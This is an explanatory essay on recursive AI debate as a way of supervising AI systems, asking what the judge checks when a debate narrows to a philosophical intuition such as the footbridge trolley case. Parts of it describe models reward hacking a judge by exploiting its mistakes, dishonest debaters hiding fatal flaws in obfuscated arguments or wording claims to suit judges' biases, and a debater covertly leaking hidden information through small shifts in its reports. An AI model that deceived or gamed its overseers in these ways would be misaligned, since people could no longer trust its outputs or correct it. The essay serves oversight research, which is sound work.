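# Recursive AI debate when the last disputed claim is a philosophical intuition

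## How recursive debate reduces a question to one claim a judge can check

Debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems in which two systems argue before a judge, whose verdict decides which of them earns the reward. Researchers proposed it for questions that the judge could not answer alone. Nobody can check a proof of several thousand pages in an afternoon, but many people can check a single inference from it if someone finds the one the proof depends on. In recursive debate, the two systems find it. They begin with the root question, the one they have to answer, and in each round they choose one disputed part of the argument and continue only on that part. This process, called narrowing, ends at a leaf claim, the last and smallest claim, which the judge checks directly. The judge may be a person or, because people's time is expensive, a model trained to predict people's judgements.

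The proposal dates from 2018, and researchers are still developing it. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a recent form. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The other, Bob, either objects to the split or picks a sub-claim to dispute. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a large model with a simpler, non-recursive debate on mathematics problems with known answers. They think methods like debate matter most where no such answers exist, for example in "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs".

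A philosophical argument, pressed far enough, often depends on an intuition, which is a judgement that something is so, made without deriving it from stated reasons. No record, measurement or calculation settles it. It is then unclear what the judge should check, and whether narrowing the debate to that intuition has made the root question any easier.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. Nobody assigns the agents sides, so they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human reads the exchange and picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses, and an agent that sees a flaw in its opponent's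 answer has a strong reason to expose it. After training, the agent can answer questions without a debate.

The approach depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

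"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge may already feel ready to decide for him. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Each of these statements could change the judge's mind, so the debate continues even if the judge feels sure. It ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes a further statement could change the judge's mind.

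By then, the agents haven't mentioned Hawaii, the beaches, or the February weather in Alaska. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible statements and replies as a tree, which branches wherever an agent could have said something else. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows one path through it.

One path through a debate can tell the judge about the paths not taken. Take a debate of two moves, in which Alice names a destination and Bob may name a better one. If Alice's choice is not the best available, a strong Bob will name something better and win. So when Bob tries as hard as he can and finds nothing better, the judge has evidence that no unnamed destination is better. The same reasoning applies at each further exchange, and it explains why an agent may not switch arguments halfway. If Alice first names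 Alaska and then answers Bob's case for Bali with "no, Hawaii", she has admitted that Alaska was the wrong answer, and she loses. The paper compares debate to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a single professional move can still count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave a similar picture on the podcast AXRP (2021). One debater has a tree in mind, and the other moves down through it looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a leaf with no flaw, the judge can be confident about the whole tree. That confidence depends on the searcher's skill, because a weak searcher's failure to find a flaw is poor evidence that there is none. It depends just as much on the judge being able to recognise a flawed leaf.

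### Counting primes with a judge who can check only one number

Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example in which both requirements hold. The root question is how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. The judge cannot count them all but can add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. The protocol works on a range of any size, but a range of sixteen numbers is enough to illustrate it.

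There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven, or the judge will see the mistake at once. Since seven is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits that half, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Part Bob disputes |
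|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

Alice has now said that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by claiming five primes between 1 and 8, but Bob would have challenged that count, and she would have ended up calling 1, 4, 6 or 8 prime. Only the true total, six, was safe, because she could then have given a correct count at every split, leaving Bob no false claim to challenge.

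The saving grows quickly with the size of the range. Sixteen numbers take four splits and about a million take twenty, and the judge still tests only one number at the end. Irving and colleagues go on from examples like this one to a general theorem about which problems such a game can solve, given ideal players and a judge that is a fixed algorithm.

### Rules for arguments in ordinary language

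Arguments in ordinary language are harder to split in half. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues published a set of rules for such arguments after finding that a dishonest debater could evade awkward questions in free-form debates.

Each round starts with one claim and one objection to it, each defended by a debater. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. Each argument, together with the claim or objection it supports, can be at most 250 characters long. Each debater may then raise objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. A debater who faces an objection can either concede it, which makes it part of their own argument, or challenge it, which stakes the debate on the objection being mistaken. The debaters then begin a new round about just one challenged objection, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. The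 rules do not specify who picks the objection; to be conservative, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick.

The debate has a depth limit that drops by one each round. When the limit reaches zero, or when no challenged objection is left, the judge reads the transcript, focusing on the last round, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached. The judge is also told to assume that exactly one of the two debaters is trying to be helpful and make only true claims.

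One problem with short claims is that they can be ambiguous. In one physics problem that Barnes and colleagues used, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and its air, or only the remaining ice. The displacement increases under only one of these readings, and an increase would cause a spill only under the other. The dishonest debater can therefore defend whichever step the honest debater attacks by switching to the reading that makes that step true.

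Cross-examination keeps a debater from reinterpreting an earlier claim to escape an attack. The other debater may send a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of its opponent, taken from when the opponent wrote the disputed passage. The copy hasn't seen the later attack, so it can't adapt its answer to it. If the answer is consistent, the honest debater knows which step to attack, and if not, it can show the judge the contradiction. Such copies are easy to make with AI systems, but human debaters can only approximate them.

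Barnes and colleagues also apply the rules to counting primes. Their dishonest debater claims nine primes up to 20, where there are eight, then five up to 10, where there are four, and finally two "between 5 and 10". Under cross-examination, the copy has to define "between" and says it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so only 7 qualifies. If 5 had counted too, there would have been two primes, but the sub-claims would no longer have supported the total, and the honest debater would have attacked that step.

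### A debate that ends in "this seems wrong"

Debaters can argue a moral question under the same rules, such as whether it is wrong to push one man off a footbridge to save five. This case is a thought experiment, an imagined situation meant to elicit a judgement that bears on a theory. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagines a runaway trolley heading for five workmen. You are on a footbridge over the track, next to a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to shove him into its path. Everyone Thomson had asked about the case said that this would not be permissible, and she asks why.

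Suppose Alice defends the claim "it is wrong to push him". (The exchange is invented, though most of the arguments are Thomson's.) She argues that pushing the man infringes one of his rights, and that saving five lives does not justify infringing a right of that weight. Bob objects that it is sometimes permissible to save five people even though one dies as a result. He cites another of Thomson's cases, in which a bystander can throw a switch and send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson thinks the bystander may do so. Alice concedes the objection and uses the case to draw a distinction. She argues that turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's right, whereas toppling a person off a bridge does.

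Cross-examination can also settle what Alice means by "wrong". Thomson allows that the bystander may be wronging the one workman, even though he acts permissibly. So Bob asks an earlier copy of Alice whether "wrong" means that pushing infringes a right or that nobody may do it. The copy answers that nobody may do it, so Alice can no longer win by defending the weaker claim that pushing infringes a right.

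Bob then objects that if the switch case shows that one death is acceptable to save five lives, adding something as small as a shove can hardly make it unacceptable. Alice challenges this claim, which becomes the only subject of the next round. She can say, with Thomson, that the right not to be toppled onto a trolley track is "on any view a stringent right". Bob asks what makes it stringent enough to outweigh five lives. Alice replies that when the judge pictures the two cases side by side, with the same number of deaths in each, throwing the switch seems acceptable and pushing the man seems wrong. The depth limit has now reached zero, so the judge has to rule on the claim "this seems wrong".

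The debate has narrowed to an intuition, so the judge no longer has to consider the number of deaths, the meaning of "wrong", or whether killing is ever permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) defines intuitions as mental states or events in which a proposition seems true, and describes several accounts of them. David Lewis held that they are simply opinions. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some may be inclinations towards a belief that fall short of accepting it, and George Bealer thinks of them as a distinct kind of conscious episode.

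Philosophers often test general theories by the method of cases, in which an intuition about one imagined situation counts against a theory that implies the opposite. Act utilitarianism, for example, holds that an act is right if and only if it maximises well-being. It implies that a surgeon may kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients, and many people reject the theory because killing the visitor seems impermissible. A debate whose root question is whether act utilitarianism is true could therefore end at much the same leaf claim as the footbridge debate.

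### What made the prime check decisive

Both debates followed the rules, and each ended with a small claim. The check on 15 was decisive because the leaf claim had a right answer, the judge got it right, and that answer settled the root question. These three conditions are this reference's own analysis of the example.

Because 15 has a right answer, one can score the judge's opinion against a ground truth, an answer fixed independently of that opinion. Kenton and colleagues kept the answer key to their mathematics problems out of the debate training and used it only for measurement. When they trained a model without an opponent to criticise it, its reward from the judge kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They could see this only because they had the key, since the reward alone looked like steady improvement.

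Barnes and colleagues looked for questions with "clearly one right answer" for anyone who understands the problem. Several promising questions failed because the team, while writing the dishonest side's arguments, found a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped that stating the set-up more carefully would often fix this. More detail about the trolley would not help in the same way, because Alice and Bob can agree on every physical fact about the footbridge and still disagree. Philosophers also dispute whether moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. The instruction to assume that exactly one debater makes only true claims fits badly too, since two people can sincerely report opposite reactions to the footbridge.

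A claim can have a right answer that the judge cannot find. Irving and colleagues remark that it is impossible to debate usefully whether a coin flip came up heads or tails "if the coin is never revealed". Both debaters can describe the coin as they please, and the judge has no reason to reward the one who is telling the truth. Their image game avoids this problem. Two people who can see a photograph argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel and cannot lie about it. The argument narrows to a spot where their descriptions conflict, and the pixel there settles it. In the physical sciences, a later experiment can sometimes settle a thought experiment in the same way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) notes that such testing is obviously not available for philosophical ones.

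If there is a moral fact about pushing the man, it may be like the covered coin. The judge has a reaction to the case, but nobody has shown whether the reaction follows the fact. Irving and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They wondered whether debate could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", and suggested testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers are prone to it. That test needs an independent way to tell which sentiments are wrong. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes narrowing as a progress towards "simpler and simpler factual disputes". It lists value-laden questions among the things still to test, and warns that people may judge badly even when the debaters have reached the simplest disputed fact.

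In the prime example, arithmetic connects the leaf claim to the root question, so that step is easy to overlook. The factors of 15 show only that one of Alice's supporting counts was false. This is evidence against her total of seven because she could always have supported a true total with true counts. The footbridge debate has no such guarantee. A judge may think the push is wrong even if it doesn't seem wrong, for example because a general practice of sacrificing bystanders would end badly. Another judge may find that it seems wrong but conclude that it is permissible. Shelly Kagan has suggested that some moral intuitions are like optical illusions, which persist even in people who know better.

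Irving and colleagues had a related worry about arguments that draw on several lines of evidence. A debater can summarise them all and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they were not sure that it gives the right result in general. Moral considerations may well combine in some other way. Thomson, for example, holds that "rights trump utilities", so she does not treat the man's right as one more quantity to add to the five lives.

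## What the proofs about debate assume about the judge's last answer

When Alice claimed that 15 was prime, the judge could factor it and be certain that she was wrong. Computer scientists have proved theorems about debates on much harder questions, and all of them take the judge's answers to the leaf claims as given. The theorems show that a debate can reach the same result as a far longer procedure that uses the same human answers; they do not establish that those answers are true. We can check an arithmetic answer separately, but the difficulty with an intuition is knowing whether it is true.

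### The computation that debate imitates

Researchers call the longer procedure M. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a computation that produces every possible argument and counterargument at every stage and has a human judge, or a model of one, rule on every path through the resulting tree. M is too large to run, even for the vacation question. A debate follows only one path, but if the debaters are skilled enough, it should end with the answer M would give.

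M gets its human answers from what theorists call the human oracle, H. In computer science, an algorithm can query an oracle and get an answer in one step, but has no access to the process that produced the answer. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes the human oracle as H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over the set of answers, Y. The distributions allow for people answering differently. On the footbridge question, H might return "wrong" 80% of the time and "permissible" 20%. M(H) is the result of running M with answers from H.

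The case for debate then has two parts. Running M in full would have to give a safe answer, and the debate has to reach that answer without running M in full. The theorems concern the second part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines the correct answer to a leaf question as the answer the oracle returns, and Li and colleagues do the same. So if H returns "15 is not prime", the debate passes a true answer up to the root question. It would pass up "pushing the man is wrong" or "pushing the man is permissible" in the same way.

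*Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is a short account of the same protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving. One reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people had a consistent bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could word them to suit the bias. Irving replied that safety splits into two questions: whether the full computation is safe, even when slightly perturbed, and whether training for debate produces something close to it. A systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe, even if training approximates it well. Suppose that every judge recoils from the thought of touching the man on the footbridge, and that the recoil has no moral significance. M would then expand every argument about the case, and each path would end in the same recoil.

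### A safety case that leaves out value judgements

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside the AI company that trained it by debate. They separate two claims. The first is that the trained system's outputs match slightly perturbed outputs of M, and they expect a mathematical proof to support it. The second is that, for most tasks, all slightly perturbed outputs of M are true, and this claim needs evidence about people.

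They expect random errors to cancel out during training, and worry only about systematic errors, which judges make in the same direction each time. For example, if each judge independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of eleven judges will be right about 99% of the time. But if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, because most people make the same mistake, the majority of eleven will be right only about 25% of the time, so asking more people makes the result worse.

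Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates to measure the systematic error. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' answers with ground truth, though good results there may not carry over to other subjects. Without ground truth, researchers could at least check whether the judgements look roughly reasonable and whether they show any known bias, but this would miss undiscovered biases. Buhl and colleagues also leave open how much systematic error is acceptable, and they think getting good human input will likely be one of the most challenging parts of the case.

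Partly for this reason, the safety case covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes questions that involve value judgements, such as the footbridge question. Buhl and colleagues expect people to have less systematic bias in AI research, where they think moral and emotional bias is probably less common.

AI research still relies on intuitions, though. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics that people learn from many examples, and they mention research taste, which can be hard to defend by deductive argument. A scientist who senses that an experiment will fail, but can't say why, is in much the same position as a judge to whom the push seems wrong. The debaters have no further reasons to give. One difference is that someone can test the scientist's hunch by running the experiment.

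### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Early experiments cast doubt even on the first claim, that debate matches M. *Debate update* (2020), Barnes's account of these experiments with human debaters and judges, reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. M would expose the error because it checks everything, but a debate may miss it.

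Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that it is prime. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. Alice splits the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he picks an interval at random, it probably contains no factor, and he loses the debate even though he was right. Bob didn't have this problem when the debate was about counting the primes up to 16, because he could always work out which half Alice had miscounted.

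Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in response. Alice, the prover, answers the root question and splits it into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn.

Until the last round, the scoring depends only on whether Bob's probabilities fit together. Suppose he gives 0.6 to "it is wrong to push him", and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for her sub-claims imply 0.9 for the original claim, Alice gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a factor that grows each round. If they imply 0.6, she gains nothing on average. In the last round, the human answer replaces Bob's probabilities. Rewards are largest in that round, so Bob is penalized at the end if he has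 been consistently wrong from the start.

Suppose Alice splits the range of possible factors of the hard-to-factor number into ten intervals, and Bob gives each one a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose an interval without one, where Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she then splits that interval the same way, his next estimates are off by at most 0.01, so she earns almost nothing by lying.

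Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this protocol. If Alice lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her reward low on average over many questions, using computing effort comparable to hers up to a large factor. The bound on his effort includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split, and with ten sub-claims that is about a billion. If Alice tells the truth, she can secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable.

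Under the first of these conditions, the correct answer to a leaf question is whatever H returns. When the question is about an intuition, Alice therefore answers "correctly" by predicting how the judge will react, and she doesn't need a view about whether that reaction is sound.

### Stability

The stability condition is meant to rule out arguments whose conclusions depend on small changes in the judgements fed into them. Take the correct answers to the sub-claims, and replace them with uncertain answers, each of which has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are correlated,

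Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ · ε.

A small ρ means that the conclusion tolerates error well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be flawed, which is a quarter of those in favour. If the flaws could lie in any of the favourable studies with equal probability, each study has a one-in-four chance of being flawed, and that is just enough to change the conclusion with certainty. So ρ is 4. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it. This introduced an error into the main theorem, which three authors who joined later found and fixed.)

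Arguments whose premises must all be true are much less stable. Suppose a judge finds ten premises intuitively plausible, gives each a probability of 0.90, and treats them as independent. The probability that all ten are true is 0.90^10, or about 0.35, so the judge should reject the conclusion. At 0.95 each, the probability would be about 0.60, and the judge should accept the conclusion. The verdict changes at about 0.93, and a judge reacting to an imagined case probably could not tell whether their confidence in a premise is above or below that.

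The probability that all ten premises are true also depends on whether they are independent. If the same doubt applies to all ten, they may be either all true or all false, and the probability that they are all true can be as high as 0.90. If no two errors can occur together, the ten 10% chances of error add up to 100%, so one premise is certain to be false. The definition of stability allows for this worst case, so ρ is 10 for ten premises that must all hold.

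Philosophers often present arguments in this form, as a numbered list of premises that jointly entail a conclusion. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes observed that the original stability condition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, including conjunctive arguments and proofs that need every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but they require more work. One could set the protocol's limit at ρ = 10 to allow the ten premises, but the protocol's advantage over checking everything depends on ρ being much smaller than the number of sub-claims.

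If Alice's argument exceeds the limit, Bob can defeat it by slightly lowering the probability of every premise. None of his figures is wrong by enough for Alice to profit, but together they make the conclusion fail. This works whether the conclusion is true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the loss of some true conclusions because their protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it errs on the side of rejecting them. Buhl and colleagues describe the outcome for such questions as no answer, which is safe but not useful. In the ten-premise example, the debate would leave the root question open even if all ten premises were true.

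An honest Alice may find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that she can always do so when the human-judgeable claims have enough independent evidence behind them. The construction uses majority voting and goes back to John von Neumann. They add that somebody must have reason to believe the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a judge who receives three pieces of evidence could tell. It is not obvious what would count as independent evidence for an intuition. Judgments about ten variants of the footbridge case, with a different victim or a different height of bridge, may all come from a single reaction. Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety case, found it similarly unclear what independent evidence would look like for questions of mathematical taste, such as whether a textbook would prove one theorem using another.

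### Testing for sensitivity before anything else

The protocol of Li and colleagues handles the same class of problems more simply. Before Bob objects to Alice's split or picks a sub-claim to dispute, he calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in her answers to the sub-claims, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds the agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation. He needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument, but he doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false.

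If Alice's original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of moving from a false claim to a false sub-claim, and at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false leaf after d rounds. The following figures apply this rule to three kinds of argument over three rounds.

| What Alice's conclusion requires in each round | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of reaching a false leaf | Leaves in the full tree |
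|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 sub-claims are true | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most of 99 are true, and she says 66 are | about 4 | about 1 in 60 | 970,299 |
| Most of 99 are true, and she says 50 are | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 970,299 |

When ten premises must all hold, Bob does no better than he would by picking leaves at random, and repeating the debate until he is likely to succeed takes at least as much work as checking every leaf. With a comfortable majority, a few hundred debates would replace nearly a million checks.

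The protocol of Li and colleagues also improves on the guarantees of prover-estimator debate. In prover-estimator debate, dishonesty gives no advantage on average over a range of questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on what Alice does. In the new protocol, the guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. As before, when the debate reaches a leaf, Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

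Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box. Classical results in computer science get around such limits by using the internal structure of a computation. Doing the same with a human judge, they write, would require the ability to "read the code" behind the judgement, and they think it implausible that the classical methods would carry over.

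Protocols without a second debater still need the condition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a verifier who can consult the human oracle. They cite an earlier proof that no such protocol works efficiently for every computation. If the output depends on every human answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all. Their own protocols work when the computation is ε-robust, meaning that changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers leaves the output the same. In the most efficient version, the number of human answers the verifier needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so an argument that tolerates errors in 1% of the answers needs on the order of a hundred checks.

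Chen and colleagues think it natural to require robustness of anything that relies on human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result means little if one mistake can overturn it. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps if the mistakes are independent. But if everyone who hears the footbridge case has the same mistaken reaction, the answers to the rephrased questions will be wrong too, and errors will no longer be a small fraction of the answers.

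### Letting Bob overrule a few human answers

Irving's 2025 post addresses systematic error. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. He then changes the rules of the debate so that Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold whichever questions H got wrong, up to that fraction.

Before the debate, Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate would put a marked question to the human oracle, Bob may replace the oracle's answer with any answer he likes. If people are wrong on no more than that fraction of questions, Bob could mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers, so Alice can't rely on the judges' mistakes. But Bob may also overrule correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that still works after he has made the most damaging changes allowed.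 Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has such an argument.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely leaf questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite up to ten answers. If Alice's case against pushing the man rests on one thought experiment, Bob can change its answer to "the push seems fine". If she adds nine variants, he can change all ten answers. If she instead had 21 different cases, all in her favour, and the majority decided, she would win, because ten rewritten answers would still leave her with eleven. But if only 15 of the 21 favoured her, Bob could reverse the result by rewriting five, which would leave her with ten against eleven.

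These rules fit badly with the method of cases. Suppose Alice argues that act utilitarianism is false because it seems impermissible for the surgeon to kill a healthy visitor. Bob rewrites that answer, and she loses. If she instead argues that the theory is true because people's judgements agree with it in all 1,000 cases, Bob rewrites one answer to create a counterexample, and she loses again. (The example is this reference's own application of Irving's rules.) A debate under this protocol could settle whether the theory is true only if the debaters first agreed on a more tolerant rule, such as a limit on how many judgements a theory may conflict with.

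### Which questions count towards the error rate

The claim that people are wrong on 1% of questions depends on how much weight each question gets. Irving calls this weighting μ and describes two candidates. One is the natural distribution, which might be the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, which is the leaf questions that come up once the debaters have learned to play well.

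Judges' error rate on the natural distribution of questions can be very different from their error rate on the questions that debaters steer towards. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that the judges err on ten. Their error rate on the natural distribution is 1%. But a debater who is rewarded based on their verdicts has an incentive to find those ten questions and steer debates towards them. If half of all debates end up there, the judges are wrong in half of the debates, even though the judges themselves haven't changed. Irving concludes that a low error rate on a natural distribution is not enough for safety.

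Both ways of measuring Bob's allowance have a problem here. If the 1% refers to the natural distribution, Bob can mark all ten questions and overrule the judges in half of all debates. This protects against their mistakes, but he could overrule them in the same way if they were right about the ten questions. If the 1% refers to the questions that debates reach, he can correct only a small part of the judges' errors, because their error rate on those questions is 50%. The assumption that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε then fails.

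Thought experiments differ from the questions people normally receive. Few people ever have to decide whether to push a stranger onto a trolley track, and philosophers design such cases to isolate considerations that usually occur together. The error rate on everyday moral questions might therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on thought experiments. The induced distribution has the advantage that researchers can observe it in the behaviour of trained debaters, whereas they may never know the natural one. With either distribution, as Irving notes, researchers are still assuming that people are right on all but a fraction ε of questions.

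Irving also proposes a way to implement the classifier. Nobody could list in advance every possible question Bob would mark, so the protocol takes a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the root question. Anyone can ask Cliff whether a given question is marked, and Cliff returns to the same snapshot each time. As in cross-examination, which inspired the idea, Bob can't accept the footbridge reaction in one branch of the argument and reject it in another. The protocol tests Cliff on random samples from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many questions. The drawback is that Cliff must have thought through a great many questions beforehand. Irving considers building up Cliff's answers gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't yet see how, since different branches may ask overlapping questions.

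### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving had written that assumptions about people should be testable by experiment. Dai pointed out that for many of the questions we would want to ask the human oracle, we have no source of ground truth to check the answers against.

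Irving offered two ways to approach ε. The first applies in cases where more resources, such as teams with more expertise and time, will produce more accurate answers. If researchers also know μ, which he admits is hard, they can compare the ordinary answers with the better ones to get "some purchase" on ε. The second is to set ε according to what the system can still achieve. Researchers would pick a field such as AI safety research, raise ε until progress starts to suffer, and then lower it slightly. Irving said this option was not "amazing", though he expects to need the same approach for other safety settings.

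Neither suggestion helps much with a philosophical intuition. A team of philosophers with a month to think about the footbridge would give a more considered answer than a passer-by, but we could use that answer to estimate ε only if we knew it was also more accurate. The other suggestion requires a measure of progress, so that researchers notice when ε has become too large. Software engineers can check whether their programs still run, but philosophers have no comparable test for whether debates about ethics have got worse.

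Dai's other objection was an analogy to a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that correctly answers whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. No ordinary program can do this for all cases. Suppose the root question is whether a particular program stops, and Alice has no proof of her own and has to rely on the oracle. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark every one of them and stay well within his allowance. Alice then loses even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

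Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the root question, as the analogy assumes. Irving's reply dealt only with setting ε, but the steps in his post suggest that Bob does, since the snapshot of Bob comes after the question.

The analogy seems to fit philosophy fairly well if μ covers everything people might be asked. The thought experiments that bear on act utilitarianism would be a tiny fraction of those questions, so Bob could mark all of them. Alice would do better with a root question that draws support from many unrelated subjects, since Bob could not mark them all. She would also do better if μ covered only the leaf questions from debates about ethics, because the relevant cases would make up much more of the total. But to use that distribution, researchers would have to justify the claim that people answer nearly all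 of those questions correctly, and philosophers disagree about that claim.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the problem needed a much richer theory of human error than a single fixed number ε, which treats random mistakes and mistakes caused by manipulation alike. People make more mistakes when ill, tired or rushed, and many of those mistakes are close to random. But when someone is manipulating them, their mistakes can all go in the direction the manipulator wants.

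### The human answer in two papers on debaters' strategies

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models human judgement as a stochastic oracle, which gives a fresh random answer each time someone repeats a question. At each step, a debater reports how probable a certain result is. If the opponent disputes the report and the step is a question for the oracle, the verifier asks the oracle many times and compares the average answer with the report. On the footbridge question, a debater who reports an 80% chance of the answer "wrong" is accurate if people answer "wrong" 80% of the time. The model does not address whether those people are right.

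Holland and colleagues study what a debater can do without ever causing a wrong verdict. Their example is a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to consider. In the mathematical version, the debater knows the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question and shifts each probability slightly upwards for yes or downwards for no. If the shift is small enough, it barely affects the debater's chance of winning. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T before it levels off, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of rounds. A debater who halves the shift therefore needs about four times as many rounds to leak as much.

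As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a debater whose reports have drifted in one direction over many rounds. They again measure drift against the oracle's own answers. In the bridge example, the choice of evidence doesn't change the correct verdict, because whether the bridge is unsafe doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. But if the description of a case affects how it seems, a debater could use the same freedom to change the correct verdict on a leaf claim of the form "this seems wrong".

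Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask how debaters learn what a judge will accept. The debaters do not initially know the judge's standard, represented as a function v*, and they see only the verdict after each debate. The paper defines the true answer to a question as the one a debater can defend under v* against every possible reply. Truth therefore depends on the judge here too, although on an idealised one. The actual judge may depart from v* in at most k rounds.

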